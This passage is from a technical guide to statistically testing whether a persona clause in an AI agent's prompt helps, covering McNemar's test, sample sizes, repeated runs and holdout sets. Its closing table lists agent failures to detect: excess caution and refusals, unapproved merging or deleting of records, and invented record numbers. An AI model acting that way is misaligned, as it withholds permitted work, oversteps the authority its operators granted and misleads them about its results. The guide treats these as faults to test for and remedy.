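Both prompts must be tested on the same tasks from the same starting point, so software should restore the database before every run. Jarmak rejected one of her own experimental designs because one condition altered the project files before the agent saw them.

McNemar's test then uses only the tasks whose outcome changed. Let *b* be the number that the role fixed and *c* the number that it broke. Tasks that passed both times or failed both times don't help to show which prompt is better. If the role makes no difference, each changed task is equally likely to be a fix or a break, like a coin toss. The *p*-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the real one in *b* + *c* tosses. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which evaluates a Yiddish language model, uses this exact version of the test. With more than about 25 changed tasks, a simpler formula gives nearly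 the same answer:

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

The result is significant at the 5% level if χ² is above 3.84.

In Kim and colleagues' reasoning experiment, the persona had no clear net effect on AQuA but made results on Coin Flip worse. On AQuA, it fixed 40 of 254 answers and broke 35, so χ² is 25/75, or 0.33. The exact *p*-value is 0.64, which means that a persona with no net effect would produce a split at least this uneven 64% of the time. On Coin Flip, it fixed 20 of 500 answers and broke 90, so χ² is 4,900/110, or 44.5. The chance that a persona with no net effect would produce a split at least that uneven is less than one in a billion.

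The developer should also calculate the size of the change. With *n* tasks, the net change is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is:

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

For AQuA the net change is +2.0 points, with a 95% interval from −4.7 to +8.6, which is compatible with no effect, a useful gain or a harmful loss. For Coin Flip the change is −14.0 points (−17.9 to −10.1), so the persona clearly hurt performance.

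Comparing many prompts this way produces false alarms. Eight prompts make 28 pairs, and if all eight were equally good, an average of 1.4 pairs would still look significantly different. Choosing the main comparison in advance avoids most of these false alarms. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compared three prompts on the same documents, also used Cochran's Q, a test of whether several prompts all have the same pass rate.

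### Work out how many tasks to run

The number of tasks depends on how often outcomes change. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest net change, *δ*, that a paired test can reliably detect. If *d* is the share of tasks whose outcome changes:

*δ* = 2.80 × √(*d*/*n*)

The factor 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for a 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power. Power is the chance that the test detects a change of that size if it is real. Solving for the number of tasks gives:

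*n* = 7.85 × *d* / *δ*²

If 20% of outcomes change and the developer wants to detect a net change of 3 points, the test needs *n* = 7.85 × 0.20 / 0.03², or about 1,740 tasks. Detecting a net change half that size would take four times as many.

| Outcomes that change | Tasks to detect 3 points | Tasks to detect 5 points | Smallest change detectable with 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 870 | 310 | 8.9 points |
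| 20% | 1,740 | 630 | 12.5 points |
| 40% | 3,490 | 1,260 | 17.7 points |

A small pilot of perhaps 50 tasks gives a rough value for *d*. Pairing greatly reduces the number of tasks needed. If the developer gave the two prompts different tasks and each prompt passed about half of them, detecting a 3-point difference would take about 4,360 tasks per prompt.

### What a team with 100 tasks can conclude

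If 20 of the 100 outcomes change, McNemar's test is significant only when at least 15 change in the same direction, a net change of 10 points. If the role fixes ten tasks and breaks ten, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 9, so the team can't claim that the role is harmless.

A hundred tasks can still reveal a large failure, such as the 25-point drop when Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code as a librarian. They can also set a likely upper limit on the rate of a serious error. If none of 100 independent runs contains a forbidden deletion, the true rate is probably below 3%. Twenty changed outcomes are also few enough to read in full, and reading them may reveal a refusal or a misread instruction that the developer can fix without any statistics.

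Jarmak advises drawing no conclusion when a test could not have detected the difference that matters. The developer still has to choose a prompt, and the shorter one, without the expert sentence, is a sensible default until someone shows that the sentence helps.

### Repeat the runs

An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next with the same prompt. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, an agent using the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so its results varied on about 37% of tasks. In any comparison, therefore, some tasks will change from fail to pass or from pass to fail for reasons unrelated to the role.

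Jarmak describes a comparison in which one configuration led another by 0.054, almost entirely because of one task out of five. After three runs of each, the lead had shrunk to 0.0035, and the difference on that task was zero. She recommends at least three runs per configuration.

More runs are no substitute for more tasks, however. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty:

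*δ* = 2.80 × √((*ω*² + *σ*₁²/*K* + *σ*₂²/*K*) / *n*)

Here *K* is the number of runs per task with each prompt, *σ*₁² and *σ*₂² measure how much results vary between runs with the first and second prompt, and *ω*² measures how much the real effect differs from task to task. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable change from 13.2 points to 7.5. Even unlimited repeats would only lower it to about 6.6, because they don't reduce *ω*².

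Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point gain on their 500 tasks would typically take nine full runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point gain would take 36. Their calculation treats the tasks as fixed, so it applies to whether an agent is better on those 500 tasks, not whether it would also be better on new ones.

With several runs per task, the developer averages each task's results under each prompt and compares the averages. McNemar's test no longer applies, because an average such as two passes in three is neither a pass nor a fail. Using a different paraphrase in each run checks whether the results depend on the wording, without adding runs. It also helps to alternate between the prompts, so that a change in the supplier's service affects both.

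Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to reduce variation unless the agent will run at that temperature in use. Bjarnason and colleagues' results support this advice. In one set-up, temperature 0 cut DeepSWE-preview's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4% and left the spread between runs unchanged.

If the database agent will work unattended, the share of tasks it passes on every run may be a better measure than its average score. A role that raises the average but makes the agent less consistent could be a poor choice.

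### Count related tasks as a group

Repeated runs of the same task are not independent results. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of memory in software agents, runs each of its 60 tasks three times and treats the results as 60 groups, not 180 independent results. In one comparison, among the runs where two systems' results differed, the first system won 21 and lost 15. When the systems' labels were randomly swapped, a whole group at a time, a difference at least as large appeared about 52% of the time (*p* = 0.52). Treating the runs as independent would have given a *p*-value of about 0.41, overstating the evidence.

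Different tasks can be related too. If the developer makes 100 database tasks from 20 templates, the five tasks from one template may all pass or fail for the same reason. With a correlation of 0.5 between the role's effects within a template, the 100 tasks are worth only about 33 independent ones:

100 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) = 33

In Miller's analysis of DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error. *Agents' Last Doubt* accounts for similar grouping by resampling whole families of tasks to calculate its intervals, and a developer can resample whole templates in the same way.

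### Choose on one set and confirm on another

Developers often try several versions of a role and keep the best. That version's score then overstates how well it works, because picking the highest score favors versions that scored well by chance. The same effect made the best of 54 personality profiles look much better than the worst.

Jadhav and colleagues' strongest test on GPT-4o-mini has a related problem. They compared the best prompt with one addition to the worst prompt with three and found a *p*-value of 0.004, which doesn't account for their having picked the two extremes.

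The remedy is to choose the best-scoring role description on one set of tasks and compare it with the functional role alone on another. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses separate evaluation and holdout sets for this purpose. Tasks from the same template should all go into the same set. If the developer rewrites the role after seeing results from the second set, the new version needs to be tested on new tasks.

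### Retest when the model changes

A test result applies to one model with one set of tools. In Jadhav and colleagues' experiment, the two GPT-4o models seemed to lose some of the gains from individual clauses when those clauses were combined, but the two GPT-4.1 models showed no such pattern. Besides the model version, prompt and tools, the developer should record the model's settings, the tools' permissions, and the versions of the tasks and the marking software. If the supplier doesn't offer a fixed model version, the dates of the runs are the best substitute.

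When the model changes, the developer has to rerun the prompts both with and without the role. Comparing the new model with the role against the old model without it would mix the effect of the role with the effect of the new model. Between full tests, regularly running a small fixed set of tasks can catch a sudden rise in refusals or format errors.

### Fix what the test finds

A role may help with one kind of task and harm another. The developer can then use the role only where it helps, as with PRISM's gate, or choose between answers produced with and without it, as with Jekyll & Hyde. Before doing either, the developer should confirm the pattern on new tasks, because almost any role will seem to help somewhere if the tasks are split into small enough groups.

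| Failure | Sign in the test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The clause has no useful effect | A large enough test rules out a gain that matters | Delete the clause |
| The persona conflicts with the job | Refusals or disclaimers that disappear with the functional role alone | Delete the clause |
| The gain depends on one wording | Paraphrases do no better than the functional role alone | Delete the clause |
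| A trait makes the agent too cautious | More revisions or questions, but no more tasks passed | Rewrite it as an instruction that says when to stop |
| The persona only prompts the agent to show its working | An irrelevant persona helps as much, and answers include more steps | Rewrite it as an instruction to carry out those steps |
| The role breaks the output format | More missing fields or overlong answers | Enforce the format in software, or leave the role out of the formatting step |
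| The agent exceeds its authority | Attempts to merge or delete records without approval | Enforce the limit in software by removing the permission |
| The agent invents details | Record numbers or figures that are not in the log | Enforce a check against the log in software, and have a person read a sample |
| The role helps some tasks and harms others | Fixes and breaks fall in different task families, and new tasks show the same pattern | Use the role only on the tasks it helps |
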